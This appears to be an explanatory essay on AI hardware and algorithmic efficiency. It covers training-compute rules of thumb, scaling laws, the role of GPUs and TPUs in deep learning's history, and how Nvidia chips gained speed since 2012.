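# AI hardware and algorithmic efficiency, and how much room they have to grow

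## What do neural networks ask of a computer?

AI hardware means the computer chips that train and run neural networks, the programs behind language models, image generators and most other AI systems. A neural network consists mainly of a very large set of numbers, which an automatic procedure adjusts over many examples until the network's outputs are right. Algorithmic efficiency is how little calculation a network needs to reach a given ability. Better chips and better algorithms both make AI cheaper, and developers have mostly used the savings to build more capable systems.

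A common argument holds that AI hardware and algorithms can still become much more efficient. Today's AI relies on neural networks and tensor processors, which are chips, or units inside chips, built to multiply matrices. Google began using its first tensor processor in 2015, and the Transformer, the network design behind today's language models, dates from 2017. The argument is that technologies this young are rarely near their best, so better chips and algorithms alone should keep improving AI for a long time. The essay *The long future of artificial intelligence* comes close to this view. It treats neural networks as a different model of computation from the classical computer, one for which engineers have been inventing new processors and number formats.

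A technology's age is weak evidence on its own of how much it can still improve. Researchers were already building simple neural networks in the 1950s, and even a young technology can reach a physical limit early. Whether there is room to improve depends on what resources the calculation uses and how much of that use is avoidable, so this section starts with the calculation.

### One layer, worked by hand

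A neural network works in layers. Each layer takes a list of numbers, multiplies it by a matrix (a table of numbers), and applies a simple function to each result. The numbers in the matrix are the layer's parameters, and training sets their values.

For example, a layer with two inputs and two outputs might have a matrix with 1 and −2 in the first row and 3 and 1 in the second. For the input (3, 2), the first output is 1×3 + (−2)×2 = −1 and the second is 3×3 + 1×2 = 11. If the simple function replaces negative numbers with zero, as a common choice does, the layer outputs (0, 11). Without this function, extra layers would add nothing, since two matrix multiplications in a row are equivalent to one multiplication by some other matrix.

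A second input, (4, 1), gives 2 and 13. A computer can handle both inputs in one operation by setting them side by side as columns:

```
( 1  −2 )   ( 3  4 )   ( −1   2 )
( 3   1 ) × ( 2  1 ) = ( 11  13 )
```

Each of the four results takes two multiplications and two additions, counting the addition that starts the running total. That makes 16 floating-point operations (FLOP) for two inputs, or 8 FLOP per input. The layer has 4 parameters, so each input takes two FLOP per parameter, and this ratio stays the same however large the matrix grows.

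Real layers differ mostly in size. Llama 3 70B, a language model that Meta released in 2024, has 80 layers. Its largest matrices measure 8,192 by 28,672, according to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024). Each layer has seven matrices, and their dimensions imply that across all 80 layers they hold about 68 billion of the model's 70 billion parameters. Nearly all the rest are in two more matrices, which convert text into numbers and back.

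### What training and inference cost

A language model reads text as tokens, short pieces that average about four characters in English. Given a sequence of tokens, it outputs a probability for every token that could come next. Inference means running the trained model to compute those probabilities, picking a token, appending it to the sequence and repeating. During training, which comes first, the model predicts the next token in existing text. The training procedure then works backwards through the layers to find how each parameter should change to make the correct token more likely.

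Two rules of thumb give the cost:

- Inference takes about 2 × parameters FLOP per token.
- Training takes about 6 × parameters × tokens FLOP in total.

The first rule is the count from the small example. *All the Transformer Math You Need to Know*, a chapter of the online textbook *How To Scale Your Model*, derives the second. The forward pass costs 2 FLOP per parameter per token. The backward pass needs two multiplications of the same size in every layer. One finds how the error depends on the layer's parameters, and the other finds how it depends on the layer's inputs, which the previous layer needs for its own backward calculation. The backward pass therefore costs 4 FLOP per parameter per token, which brings the total to 6.

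The rules come from Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, and are fairly accurate. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, counted every operation for six models of 73 million to 6.8 billion parameters, and their totals were 0.99 to 1.10 times the rules' estimates.

The rules have two exceptions. The first is attention, the step in which a Transformer compares each token with the others in its context. This is also matrix multiplication, but it multiplies data by data rather than by parameters, so the rules don't count it. In training, attention's share of the arithmetic grows with the length of the text. For a network 8,192 numbers wide, it equals the rest of the arithmetic at around 64,000 tokens, and at a million tokens it accounts for most of the arithmetic. *Context Parallelism for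 Scalable Million-Token Inference* (2024) puts attention at 4.1×10^18 FLOP for a million tokens in Meta's 405-billion-parameter model, and everything else at 8.1×10^17.

The other exception is the mixture-of-experts model, which routes each token through only a few of its many sub-networks. The count should include only the parameters that each token passes through. Trinity Large has 400 billion parameters but uses 13 billion per token, so *ÜberWeb* (2026) estimates that training it on 17 trillion tokens took 1.3×10^24 FLOP, about a fifth of the training compute for the much smaller Llama 3 70B.

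Training the 70-billion-parameter Llama model on 15 trillion tokens takes 6 × (7×10^10) × (1.5×10^13) = 6.3×10^24 FLOP. To convert this into chip time, EleutherAI's *Transformer Math* divides by the speed the chips actually achieve. Meta measured 380 to 430 trillion FLOP/s per chip, or 38–43% of the advertised peak, when it trained its largest Llama 3 model on Nvidia's H100. At 4×10^14 FLOP/s, the job takes 1.6×10^10 chip-seconds, or about 4.4 million chip-hours, which is roughly 500 years on one chip or eleven days on 16,000.

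Meta also published the hours it used, which allows a check. The figures for the two smaller models come from its Llama 3 model card, and the figure for the largest comes from its Llama 3.1 model card.

| Model | Training FLOP | Chip-hours at 4×10^14 FLOP/s | Chip-hours reported |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3 8B | 7.2×10^23 | 0.5 million | 1.3 million |
| Llama 3 70B | 6.3×10^24 | 4.4 million | 6.4 million |
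| Llama 3.1 405B | 3.8×10^25 | 26 million | 30.8 million |

The estimate is always too low, and the error is largest for the smallest model. Attention explains some of this, since it increases the arithmetic by up to a quarter for the 8B model and an eighth for the 70B. Lower utilisation on the smaller runs probably explains most of the rest. So the rule gives a good count of operations, but the chip-hours derived from it can be off by about a factor of two.

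Inference with the 70B model takes only 1.4×10^11 FLOP per token, which an H100 at the same speed would finish in a third of a millisecond. But a popular model produces a great many tokens, and after 45 trillion of them inference has used as much compute as training did.

### Why parallel chips suit this work

Each entry in the result of a matrix multiplication can be calculated without knowing the others, so in the small example, four people could each have worked out one number at the same time. An ordinary processor has a few fast cores, which are good at long chains of steps where each step depends on the last. A graphics processor, or GPU, has thousands of simple arithmetic units that work in parallel, and matrix multiplication can use them all at once.

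Besides being independent, the operations in a matrix multiplication reuse the same numbers, which helps because fetching numbers from memory is slow. Multiplying two square matrices of width n takes 2n³ operations on 2n² numbers, or n operations per number fetched, so the ratio rises from 2 at width 2 to 8,192 at width 8,192. How To Scale Your Model calls this property extremely unusual and says it is much of the reason developers favour networks dominated by matrix multiplication, since larger networks make it easier to keep the arithmetic units busy. Tensor processors exploit this reuse with grids of multipliers (systolic arrays) that pass numbers to their neighbours instead of fetching them from memory again.

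Training benefits fully from parallelism because all the text exists in advance. Meta fed its largest model 16 million tokens at each step and split the work over as many as 16,384 GPUs. Going from 8,192 GPUs to 16,384 lowered utilisation only from 43% to 41%.

Generating text is harder to parallelize because each new token depends on the one before. For a single user, the chip multiplies each matrix by a single column, performing only two operations per parameter fetched from memory. Memory bandwidth then limits the speed, unless the operator serves many users at once and uses each fetched parameter for all of them.

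### From compute to ability

FLOP counts say nothing yet about how good the resulting model is. Scaling laws make that connection. They predict a model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts text: the average of −ln p, where p is the probability that the model assigned to the token that really came next. Kaplan and colleagues, at OpenAI, found that loss falls smoothly as model size, data and compute grow, with some trends spanning more than seven orders of magnitude. Hoffmann and colleagues, at DeepMind, then trained over 400 models and fitted the formula that most later work uses:

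L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. E is the loss that even a perfect model would have, because text is partly unpredictable. The second term is the extra loss from having a limited number of parameters, and the third is the extra loss from training on a limited number of tokens.

Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) corrected the constants in *Chinchilla Scaling*. They reconstructed 240 of the data points from a published chart and found that the original fit was inaccurate, partly because of rounding and partly because the fitting program had stopped too early. Their values are E = 1.8172, A = 482.01, B = 2085.43, α = 0.3478 and β = 0.3658. With these values, the best use of a fixed training budget is to train on about 20 tokens per parameter, the same ratio Hoffmann and colleagues had used for Chinchilla, the model they built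 to test their findings.

For 70 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens, the formula gives a loss of 1.82 + 0.08 + 0.03 = 1.93. That is 214 tokens per parameter, ten times the recommended ratio. By the same formula, a model with 186 billion parameters and 3.3 trillion tokens would reach the same loss with about 40% less training compute. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains that developers deliberately overtrain small models because they are cheap to run. The larger model would need 2.7 times as much compute per token at inference, so the smaller model would use less compute overall after roughly 11 trillion tokens of use.

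These numbers are rough estimates. *Skaling* (Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues, 2026) shows that the formula works well in the middle of its range but is off by up to several percent where parameters and tokens are far out of balance. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) finds that the formula's predictions also get worse the further one extrapolates in compute. A 5% error on a loss of 1.93 would be nearly as large as the two shrinking terms combined. Videau and colleagues propose raising the sum of those two terms to a fitted power. This cut the error for the largest held-out models from 5.2% to 0.7% on their own training runs, but only from 2.5% to 2.3% on a second dataset.

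### Effective compute

The formula also shows how a better method can replace additional hardware. In 2021 DeepMind trained Gopher, with 280 billion parameters, on only 300 billion tokens, using about 5×10^23 FLOP. With the corrected constants, a model with a good balance of parameters and tokens would reach Gopher's loss with half as much compute. Chinchilla was instead trained with Gopher's full compute budget, using 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens, and it beat Gopher across a wide range of tests.

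Researchers express such gains as effective compute:

effective compute = physical compute × gain in algorithmic efficiency since a reference date

If a new method needs half the compute for the same result, its compute-equivalent gain is 2, as if the number of chips had doubled. The research group Epoch AI, which uses this definition, warns that it is oversimplified, because a method may save more at one scale than at another. The gain in Gopher's case also varies with scale. The same calculation gives about 1.6 for the smaller GPT-3 and about 3 for the larger Megatron-Turing NLG, two models of the same period trained on similar amounts of text. A quoted gain therefore means little unless the amount of compute it applies to is also given.

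Physical compute is itself the product of money spent and performance per dollar. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* reports, as of November 2026, that the training compute of frontier language models has grown 5× a year since 2020 and training costs have grown 3.5× a year. Chip performance per dollar has grown 1.49× a year since 2023. The periods differ, but the last two rates multiply to roughly the growth in compute (3.5 × 1.49 ≈ 5.2), which suggests that most of that growth came from bigger budgets. If algorithms also improved by, say, 3× a year, effective compute would grow 15× a year.

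Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025), a self-described rough note, estimates that better software could raise effective compute by about 12 orders of magnitude. It estimates that better chip technology could add about 2 more within the current way of making chips, or about 6 if chips approached the Landauer limit, the least energy that erasing a bit of information must give off as heat. Software accounts for two thirds of the higher total of about 18 orders of magnitude, but no known physical law provides a comparable benchmark for software gains.

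## Did hardware cause the present wave of AI?

Parallel chips suit neural networks, but that alone doesn't prove that the chips caused their success. Stronger evidence is that the main ideas are mostly older than the chips, and mostly started to beat other methods once researchers ran them on faster hardware. Hardware explains most of the timing of the 2012 breakthrough, although it also took a large labelled dataset and some new training methods. Hardware probably also influenced which kind of neural network became dominant. That matters for how much room is left for progress, because better approaches may exist that today's chips run badly.

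### The main ideas are decades old

Neural networks learn by backpropagation, the backward pass in training. According to Jürgen Schmidhuber's *My First Deep Learning System of 1991 + Deep Learning Timeline 1962-2013* (2013), Seppo Linnainmaa apparently first described an efficient version in 1970, without mentioning neural networks. The essay *backstory of backpropagation* adds that he did so in an unpublished master's thesis in Finnish. Paul Werbos developed the method in 1971 but could not get it published until about 1982, the year David Rumelhart reinvented it. A 1986 paper by Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams then made it widely known.

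By the end of the decade the method worked on a practical problem. *Handwritten Digit Recognition with a Back-Propagation Network* (Le Cun, Boser and colleagues, 1989) describes a convolutional network trained to read digits from US zip codes. A convolutional network slides the same small set of parameters across the whole image. Training took three days on a Sun workstation, and the network misread 3.4% of the test digits. The team then ran it on a signal-processing chip, which classified more than 30 digits per second. Cash machines later used similar networks to read cheques.

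Neural networks already worked on small problems in 1989. This network had only 2,578 parameters, a number the team kept low on purpose because they had fewer than 10,000 training examples. They expected a much larger network to fit those examples without learning to read new ones, so faster chips alone would not have removed the limit on network size.

### The turn to GPUs

Chip makers developed GPUs for computer graphics, and researchers were trying neural networks on them by 2004. *Large-scale Deep Unsupervised Learning using Graphics Processors* (Raina, Madhavan and Ng, 2009) compared how quickly an Nvidia gaming card and a dual-core processor could train restricted Boltzmann machines, simple networks that learn patterns from unlabelled data, on a million examples.

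| Network size (inputs × outputs) | Dual-core processor | GPU | Speedup |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 576 × 1,024 | 497 s | 38.6 s | 12.9× |
| 1,024 × 4,096 | 2,987 s | 184 s | 16.2× |
| 2,304 × 16,000 | 93,586 s | 1,376 s | 68.0× |
| 4,096 × 11,008 | 125,381 s | 1,726 s | 72.6× |

The largest speedups partly reflect how inefficiently the dual-core processor handled large networks. Between the second row and the last, the amount of arithmetic grows 11-fold, while the GPU's time grows 9-fold and the processor's grows 42-fold. A factor of about 16 is probably the fairer measure of the GPU's advantage in arithmetic, though the actual gap for large networks in 2009 was about 70. With a GPU, the team could train a four-layer network of 100 million parameters in about a day instead of several weeks. The earlier networks of this type that they listed had fewer than 4 million parameters.

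These gains also took software work. Copying data to and from the card could take longer than the calculation itself, so Raina and colleagues kept all the parameters in the card's memory throughout training. For another learning method, sparse coding, they had to design a new parallel algorithm, which gave a 5- to 15-fold speedup.

A result from 2010 comes close to a controlled test of old ideas on new hardware. Schmidhuber's group trained a network with plain backpropagation on a GPU and broke the record on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. Schmidhuber's survey *Deep Learning in Neural Networks* (2014) says this seemed to make hardware more important than advances in algorithms. The group also distorted the training images to create extra examples, so the test was not fully controlled. In 2011 the group's convolutional networks, also run on GPUs, won a traffic-sign contest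 with an error rate of 0.56%, about half the rate of human test subjects and a sixth of the rate of the best non-neural method.

The result that changed the field came a year later. Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton, at the University of Toronto, trained a convolutional network with 60 million parameters, now called AlexNet, on 1.2 million labelled photographs from the ImageNet collection. Training took five to six days on two Nvidia GTX 580 gaming cards. In the ImageNet contest, each program gave five guesses per photograph and failed if none was right. The Toronto entry, which averaged several networks, failed on 15.3% of photographs, compared with 26.2% for the runner-up. The team expected faster GPUs and bigger datasets to be enough to improve its results.

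By a rough calculation, training AlexNet would have taken about 60,000 years on a workstation from the late 1980s. Processing one photograph takes about 1.4 billion FLOP. Training takes three times as much per photograph, and the network went through the collection about 90 times, for a total of about 5×10^17 FLOP. A related network that Le Cun's team also published in 1989 needed about 6×10^10 FLOP, and training it took three days on such a workstation.

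AlexNet's two GPUs were about 4 million times faster than the workstation that trained the 1989 network, and its training run was only about twice as long, so nearly all of the growth in compute between the two networks came from better hardware. Since 2020, most of the growth in training compute has instead come from bigger budgets.

GPUs account for only part of that factor of 4 million. The timings reported by Raina and colleagues imply that their dual-core processor reached about 14 billion FLOP/s at its best, about 55,000 times the speed of the 1989 workstation. That gain came from two decades of progress in ordinary processors, and AlexNet's GPUs were about 70 times faster still. AlexNet would have taken a little over a year to train on the dual-core processor.

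A large company could have made up for the lack of GPUs by buying many more conventional processors. In 2012 Google used 16,000 processor cores to train a network that learned to recognise cats, and a year later a small set of GPUs handled the same task. Without GPUs, the breakthrough would probably have come some years later and from a richer laboratory.

### Rebuilding the 1989 network

The comparison with AlexNet changes the hardware, the data and the methods at once. In 2022 Andrej Karpathy, then known for leading Tesla's AI team, separated their effects by rebuilding the sister network from 1989, which has 9,760 parameters. He believed the original dataset had been lost, so he drew 7,291 training digits and 2,007 test digits from MNIST. Training took 90 seconds on a laptop's processor, about 3,000 times faster than in 1989. An A100, a powerful Nvidia GPU, was slower than the laptop,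 most likely because such a tiny network, trained on one example at a time, gives a GPU little to do in parallel.

Karpathy then added modern methods one after another, and separately tried more data.

| Version | Test error |
| --- | --- |
| Original, as reported in 1989 | 5.00% |
| Karpathy's rebuild | 4.09% |
| + modern error measure and rule for updating parameters | 3.59% |
| + randomly shifted copies of the images | 2.19% |
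| + dropout and a simpler function after each layer | 1.59% |
| 1989 methods with 7 times more data | 2.74% |
| Modern methods with 7 times more data | 1.25% |

Dropout means switching off random parts of the network during training, so that it cannot rely too much on any one of them. Together the modern methods cut errors by about 60% without making the network any larger. They also made training almost four times longer, but Le Cun's team could still have trained the improved version in about 12 days in 1989. For this network, they lacked the methods rather than the hardware, which counts against a pure hardware explanation.

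Still, Karpathy could try a change in a few minutes, while each attempt would have taken the 1989 team days. Faster hardware probably helped researchers find the methods as well as run them. Some methods are also useful only at scale. For example, Karpathy left out residual connections, which let information skip past layers, because they matter mainly in much larger networks.

More data alone cut errors by a third, but that run used about 30 times as many training steps as the original and would have taken three months on the 1989 workstation. After these changes, Karpathy ran out of easy improvements and concluded that going much further would take a bigger network, and so a bigger computer. The small differences in the table are uncertain, since 0.34 percentage points is only about seven test digits.

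### Why the Transformer suits parallel chips

AlexNet handled images. Until 2017 the leading networks for text were recurrent, and the best known was the LSTM, from 1997. A recurrent network reads one token at a time and keeps a running summary of what it has read, called the hidden state:

h_t = f(h_{t−1}, x_t)

Here x_t is the current token and h_{t−1} is the summary after the previous one. The network needs each summary to compute the next, so a text of 8,192 tokens takes 8,192 steps in sequence, however many arithmetic units the chip has. Training on many texts in parallel gives the chip more work at each step, but *Attention Is All You Need* (2017), which introduced the Transformer, points out that memory limits how many long texts fit at once.

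During training, each layer of a Transformer receives the whole text as the columns of one matrix and multiplies it by the layer's parameters in a single operation. Attention then compares the tokens with each other directly, without a running summary. Only the layers have to run in order, and Llama 3 70B has 80 of them regardless of the text's length.

The drawback of this design, as *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) explains, is that doubling the length of a text quadruples the computation needed for attention. The Transformer does more arithmetic, but it doesn't have to finish processing one token before starting the next, which suits a chip with thousands of arithmetic units. The first Transformer reached a new state of the art in translation after as little as twelve hours of training on eight GPUs. A trained Transformer can also process a prompt in parallel, since all the prompt's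 tokens are available at once. It loses this advantage when it writes the answer, because Transformers and recurrent networks both generate text one token at a time. A recurrent network also needs less memory at that stage.

If the LSTM lost only because it trained slowly, then removing that handicap should make it competitive. Danieli, Rodríguez and colleagues (2025), in *ParaRNN*, tried this at Apple. Their method works in three steps:

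1. Guess all the hidden states of a text at once.
2. Check how far each guess is from what the formula above requires.
3. Correct all the guesses together with Newton's method, which replaces a hard equation with a linear approximation, and repeat.

The linear approximation allows parallel work. A chip can combine linear steps in pairs, then combine the pairs, and so on, so a text of 8,192 tokens takes 13 rounds instead of 8,192 steps. Three corrections were enough for the networks the team tested. The method ran up to 665 times faster than the sequential calculation. The team used it to train LSTM-style models of 7 billion parameters that predicted text about as well as Transformers of similar size.

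This suggests that a poor fit with the hardware did hold recurrent networks back. However, Danieli and colleagues first had to simplify the LSTM, because the corrections would have taken far too much computation with the original design, so the version that did well had itself been redesigned for parallel chips. In controlled experiments, Transformers also need fewer FLOP than LSTMs to reach the same loss at large scale. Parallelism cannot explain that difference, because the number of FLOP doesn't depend on how fast a chip performs them.

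### The bitter lesson and the hardware lottery

Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, generalizes from cases like these in *The Bitter Lesson* (2019). He argues that general methods that make use of computation win in the long run because computation keeps getting cheaper. Researchers tend to work as if the available compute were fixed, which leaves building in human knowledge as one of the few ways to improve a program. A simpler method then overtakes that program once compute grows. Sutton's examples include chess, where the program that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on deep search with special hardware, to the dismay of many researchers who had tried to program human understanding of the game.

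The history of image recognition fits this rule only partly. Le Cun and colleagues built knowledge about images into their network, such as the fact that a useful feature can appear anywhere in a picture, and they credited the network's success to this knowledge. AlexNet, the winning method of 2012, kept the same design, so it still contained human knowledge even though it was much more general than its rivals.

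Sutton treats compute as a single resource that any general method can use. Hooker (2020), in *The Hardware Lottery*, stresses that a given chip runs some calculations more efficiently than others. An idea wins the hardware lottery when it succeeds because it suits the available hardware and software, rather than because it is better than the alternatives. Neural networks are the main example of an idea that lost for a long time. Most of their components existed by 1989, but ordinary processors were bad at the matrix multiplication they require. Most AI research before then had used hand-written logical rules, which suited the popular programming languages LISP and Prolog. Hooker calls the arrival of GPUs a fluke because their makers designed them for graphics.

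If unsuitable hardware held back neural networks for decades, today's hardware could be holding back something better. Hooker estimated that a new chip costs $30–80 million and takes two to three years to develop, so chip makers design for models they expect to stay in use. The new chips then make those same models even cheaper to run. Nvidia advertises about 15 times more FLOP/s on its H100 for 16-bit matrix multiplication than for ordinary 32-bit arithmetic. An approach that cannot use matrix multiplication therefore gets about an order of magnitude fewer FLOP/s from the same chip.

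In *Machine Learning Systems are Stuck in a Rut* (2019), Google researchers Paul Barham and Michael Isard describe how capsule networks ran reasonably well on ordinary processors but very slowly on GPUs and tensor processors. Capsule networks are image networks meant to cope better with rotated objects and with how parts form a whole. Barham and Isard blame software as well as chips. Programming tools for accelerators rely on large, heavily tuned routines for common operations, and a new idea that doesn't fit those routines runs slowly. The case shows that lock-in makes new ideas harder to try, but not that the field missed a better one, since nobody knows how good capsule networks would have become on suitable chips.

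One reply is that researchers also shape hardware. *First Tragedy, then Parse* (2023) recommends writing algorithms for chips that are not yet widely available, which helps create a market for them. The history since 2012 supports this. Google, for example, built its tensor processors because neural networks had already proved useful. *Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) accepts that the hardware lottery speeds up research on whatever suits current chips, but warns that chips designed for Transformers could lead researchers to neglect alternatives such as text diffusion, which refines many words at once. Text diffusion is a doubtful example, because text diffusion models usually contain Transformers and suit parallel chips well.

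Hooker also doubted that making networks larger would keep improving results, and compared the effort to building "a ladder to the moon". The evidence included two image networks, where nearly doubling the parameters had raised accuracy only from 78.8% to 80%. That doubt now looks mistaken, since larger networks on matrix-multiplying chips have improved enormously since 2020. The point about lock-in still stands, because the success of one approach is little evidence about approaches that few people could afford to try. If better ones exist, using them may require new chips and new software together, which would make those gains slow and expensive to achieve.

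### Dividing the credit

The survey *Efficient Processing of Deep Neural Networks* (2017) gives the standard account, in which the successes of the early 2010s came from more data, more compute and better algorithms together. It is hard to assign a percentage to each. In Karpathy's experiment, modern methods and extra data together lowered the error by 2.84 percentage points. The data accounts for 48% of that improvement if it is added first, but 12% if it is added after the methods. Neither order is more correct, and the share changes because each ingredient lowers the error less once the other is in place.

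Hardware and data deserve most of the credit for the timing of the present wave of AI. Nobody could have trained AlexNet without two decades of improvement in chips, and a network of that size would have had too little to learn from without ImageNet. The Toronto team reported that overfitting (memorising examples instead of learning general patterns) was a serious problem even with 1.2 million photographs. AlexNet would have done worse without the newest training methods, but the results of 2010 and 2011 suggest that GPU-trained networks would still have beaten their rivals before long. Credit for the Transformer is harder to divide between hardware and algorithms, because its designers chose a method that parallel chips could train quickly.

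## How did specialised chips become thousands of times faster, and can they do it again?

Between 2012 and 2024, the peak speed of Nvidia's fastest AI chip rose about 5,000-fold. Better manufacturing contributed only about a factor of 3. Most of the rest came from using shorter numbers and making each instruction do far more arithmetic. Engineers have only a few bits left to remove from the numbers and have nearly exhausted the gains from doing more arithmetic per instruction. A further factor of 10 from similar improvements looks plausible, but another factor of 5,000 would require other kinds of improvement.

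### Google's first tensor processor

In 2013 Google projected that if each user did three minutes of voice search a day, running the neural networks that recognise speech would require it to double its data centres. Its engineers responded with a chip that did little except multiply matrices, and took it from design to deployment in 15 months. *In-Datacenter Performance Analysis of a Tensor Processing Unit* (Jouppi, Young and colleagues, 2017) describes this chip, the first TPU, which Google used only for inference.

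The core of the chip is a grid of 256 × 256 cells. In every clock cycle, each cell multiplies two 8-bit integers and adds the product to a running total. With 65,536 cells and 700 million cycles per second, the chip performs 92 trillion operations per second, counting multiplications and additions separately. Control logic occupies only 2% of the chip, a much smaller share than in an ordinary processor. Before running a trained network on the chip, developers must round its parameters to 8-bit integers, a step called quantisation.

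Google compared its TPU with an Intel server processor and an Nvidia GPU from the same data centres, using six networks that represented 95% of the company's inference work.

| | Intel Haswell processor | Nvidia K80 GPU (one of its two chips) | TPU |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Peak speed (trillion operations per second) | 2.6 | 2.8 | 92 |
| Memory bandwidth (GB/s) | 51 | 160 | 34 |
| Power when busy (watts) | 145 | 98 | 40 |
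| Average speed on the six networks | 1 | 1.1 | 14.5 |
| Average weighted by actual use | 1 | 1.9 | 29.2 |

Speedups on individual networks varied widely around the averages. The TPU ran one network 60 times as fast as the GPU did, and another, an LSTM, no faster. Per watt, a server with TPUs did 17 to 34 times as much work as one with only Intel processors, and 14 to 16 times as much as one with GPUs. Excluding the host processors' power raises these ratios to 41–83 and 25–29.

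Part of the TPU's advantage came from using 8-bit arithmetic, whereas the GPU's peak speed is for floating-point numbers. Another part came from Google's limits on response time. One network had to answer within 7 milliseconds, which left too little time to collect large batches of requests. Under that limit, the GPU reached 37% of its maximum throughput and the TPU reached 80%.

Even so, the TPU averaged only 21 trillion operations per second on the six networks, less than a quarter of its peak. It needed to use each parameter about 1,350 times per fetch from memory to keep all its cells busy, but four of the networks used each one only 64 to 200 times. Jouppi and colleagues estimated that giving the TPU the GPU's faster type of memory would have roughly tripled its speed, while quadrupling the number of cells would have made it slightly slower.

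### A multiplication, cycle by cycle

The TPU's grid is a systolic array, and a 2 × 2 version can show how one works. In this example, the layer's matrix has rows (1, −2) and (3, 1). The correct output is (−1, 11) for the input (3, 2) and (2, 13) for the input (4, 1).

The chip first loads one parameter into each cell, where it stays:

```
                      output 1   output 2
first input number       1          3
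second input number     −2          1
```

In each cycle, a cell multiplies its parameter by the input number from the left and adds the partial sum from above. It then passes the new sum down and the input number to the right. The second number of each input enters from the left one cycle after the first, so that it meets the correct partial sum. Finished outputs are in bold.

| Cycle | Top left (1) | Top right (3) | Bottom left (−2) | Bottom right (1) |
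| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1×3 = 3 | | | |
| 2 | 1×4 = 4 | 3×3 = 9 | 3 + (−2)×2 = **−1** | |
| 3 | | 3×4 = 12 | 4 + (−2)×1 = **2** | 9 + 1×2 = **11** |
| 4 | | | | 12 + 1×1 = **13** |

The calculation crosses the grid as a diagonal wave. The chip reads each input number once, uses it in two multiplications, and writes no partial sums back to memory. The TPU's full-size grid uses each number it reads in 256 multiplications.

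On average, half the cells in this example are idle, because the wave takes time to enter and leave the array. Longer streams of inputs nearly remove this loss. With 1,000 inputs, the same array would finish in 1,002 cycles and its cells would be busy 99.8% of the time.

A bigger loss arises when the matrix doesn't fit the grid. One of Google's LSTMs used matrices 600 numbers wide. A 256-wide grid covers such a matrix in nine pieces, taking 18 microseconds. A 512-wide grid needs only four pieces, but each takes four times as long to load, so the total is 32 microseconds, and much of the grid holds nothing useful. For its later training chips, Google (2020) chose smaller arrays of 128 × 128. Replacing one large array with four of these raised utilisation by a factor of 1.6, but each number was used half as often. Shrinking the arrays to 64 × 64 would have raised utilisation hardly any more.

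### Where an ordinary instruction spends its energy

The systolic array saves energy because arithmetic uses little energy compared with the rest of a chip's work. *Hardware for Deep Learning* (Dally, 2023) reproduces estimates that the Stanford engineer Mark Horowitz published in 2014 for an older generation of chips. A picojoule (pJ) is a trillionth of a joule.

| Operation | Energy |
| --- | --- |
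| Multiply two 8-bit integers | 0.2 pJ |
| Multiply two 16-bit floating-point numbers | 1.1 pJ |
| Multiply two 32-bit floating-point numbers | 3.7 pJ |
| Read 32 bits from a small memory on the chip | 5 pJ |
| Read 32 bits from the main memory off the chip | 640 pJ |

Fetching one 32-bit number from main memory takes as much energy as about 170 multiplications. A processor also uses energy to fetch each instruction, decode it and collect the numbers it applies to, which on a GPU takes about 30 pJ by Dally's estimate. A general-purpose processor that reorders its instructions to save time can use 250 pJ on an instruction whose 16-bit addition takes 0.032 pJ.

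The 30 pJ overhead stays about the same whether an instruction does one multiplication or many. Nvidia therefore added instructions that do more arithmetic at once. From 2017, its GPUs had tensor cores, which multiply small matrices with a single instruction.

| Instruction | Arithmetic | Overhead relative to arithmetic | Overhead as a share of all energy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One 16-bit multiplication and addition | 1.5 pJ | 2,000% | 95% |
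| Four multiplications, added together | 6 pJ | 500% | 83% |
| 16-bit matrix instruction | 110 pJ | 27% | 21% |
| 8-bit matrix instruction | 160 pJ | 19% | 16% |

Dally lists the overheads as 2,000%, 500%, 22% and 16%. The first two are percentages of the energy used for arithmetic, but the last two fit much better as percentages of total energy. On either measure, matrix instructions removed most of the overhead.

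### Nvidia's 5,000-fold gain

Bill Dally, Nvidia's chief scientist at the time, compared two of the company's chips in a talk to a US National Academies workshop, *DL Efficiency Through Technology* (Dally, 2024). The K20X of 2012 had a peak of 3.94 trillion operations per second, and the B200 of 2024 had a peak of 20,000 trillion. He divided the gain into five factors.

| Source of the gain | Factor | What changed |
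| --- | --- | --- |
| Number formats | 32× | From 32 bits to 4 bits |
| Complex instructions | 12.5× | From single operations to matrix instructions |
| Manufacturing process | 3× | From "28-nanometre" to "4-nanometre" chips |
| Sparsity | 2× | The chip skips some multiplications by zero |
| Die size | 2× | Two large chips work as one |

These factors multiply to 4,800, close to the actual ratio of 5,076. Using an eighth of the bits made the chips 32 times faster, not just 8 times. This is probably because a multiplier combines every bit of one number with every bit of the other, so its size and energy use grow roughly with the square of the numbers' length. In Horowitz's estimates, multiplying 32-bit integers takes about 15 times as much energy as multiplying 8-bit integers.

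The 5,000-fold figure overstates the gain in useful work because it compares peak speeds and counts a 4-bit operation in 2024 as equal to a 32-bit operation in 2012. Without number formats and sparsity, the gain is 75-fold. Dally also gives a 1,250-fold gain in energy efficiency, which implies that the newer chip draws about four times as much power.

The latest step was less impressive than the series as a whole. Nvidia's B200 was five times as fast as its H100 of 2022, which had a peak of 4,000 trillion operations per second. Comparing Dally's factors with those he gave a year earlier shows that moving to 4-bit numbers contributed a factor of 2, the second chip another 2, and the manufacturing process only 1.2.

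### What remains of each factor

Larger matrix instructions can save little more energy. At 16% overhead, removing the overhead would let a chip do about 1.2 times as much arithmetic with the same energy, and larger instructions can approach that limit but not exceed it. Further savings would have to come from reducing the energy used by the arithmetic itself or by moving data.

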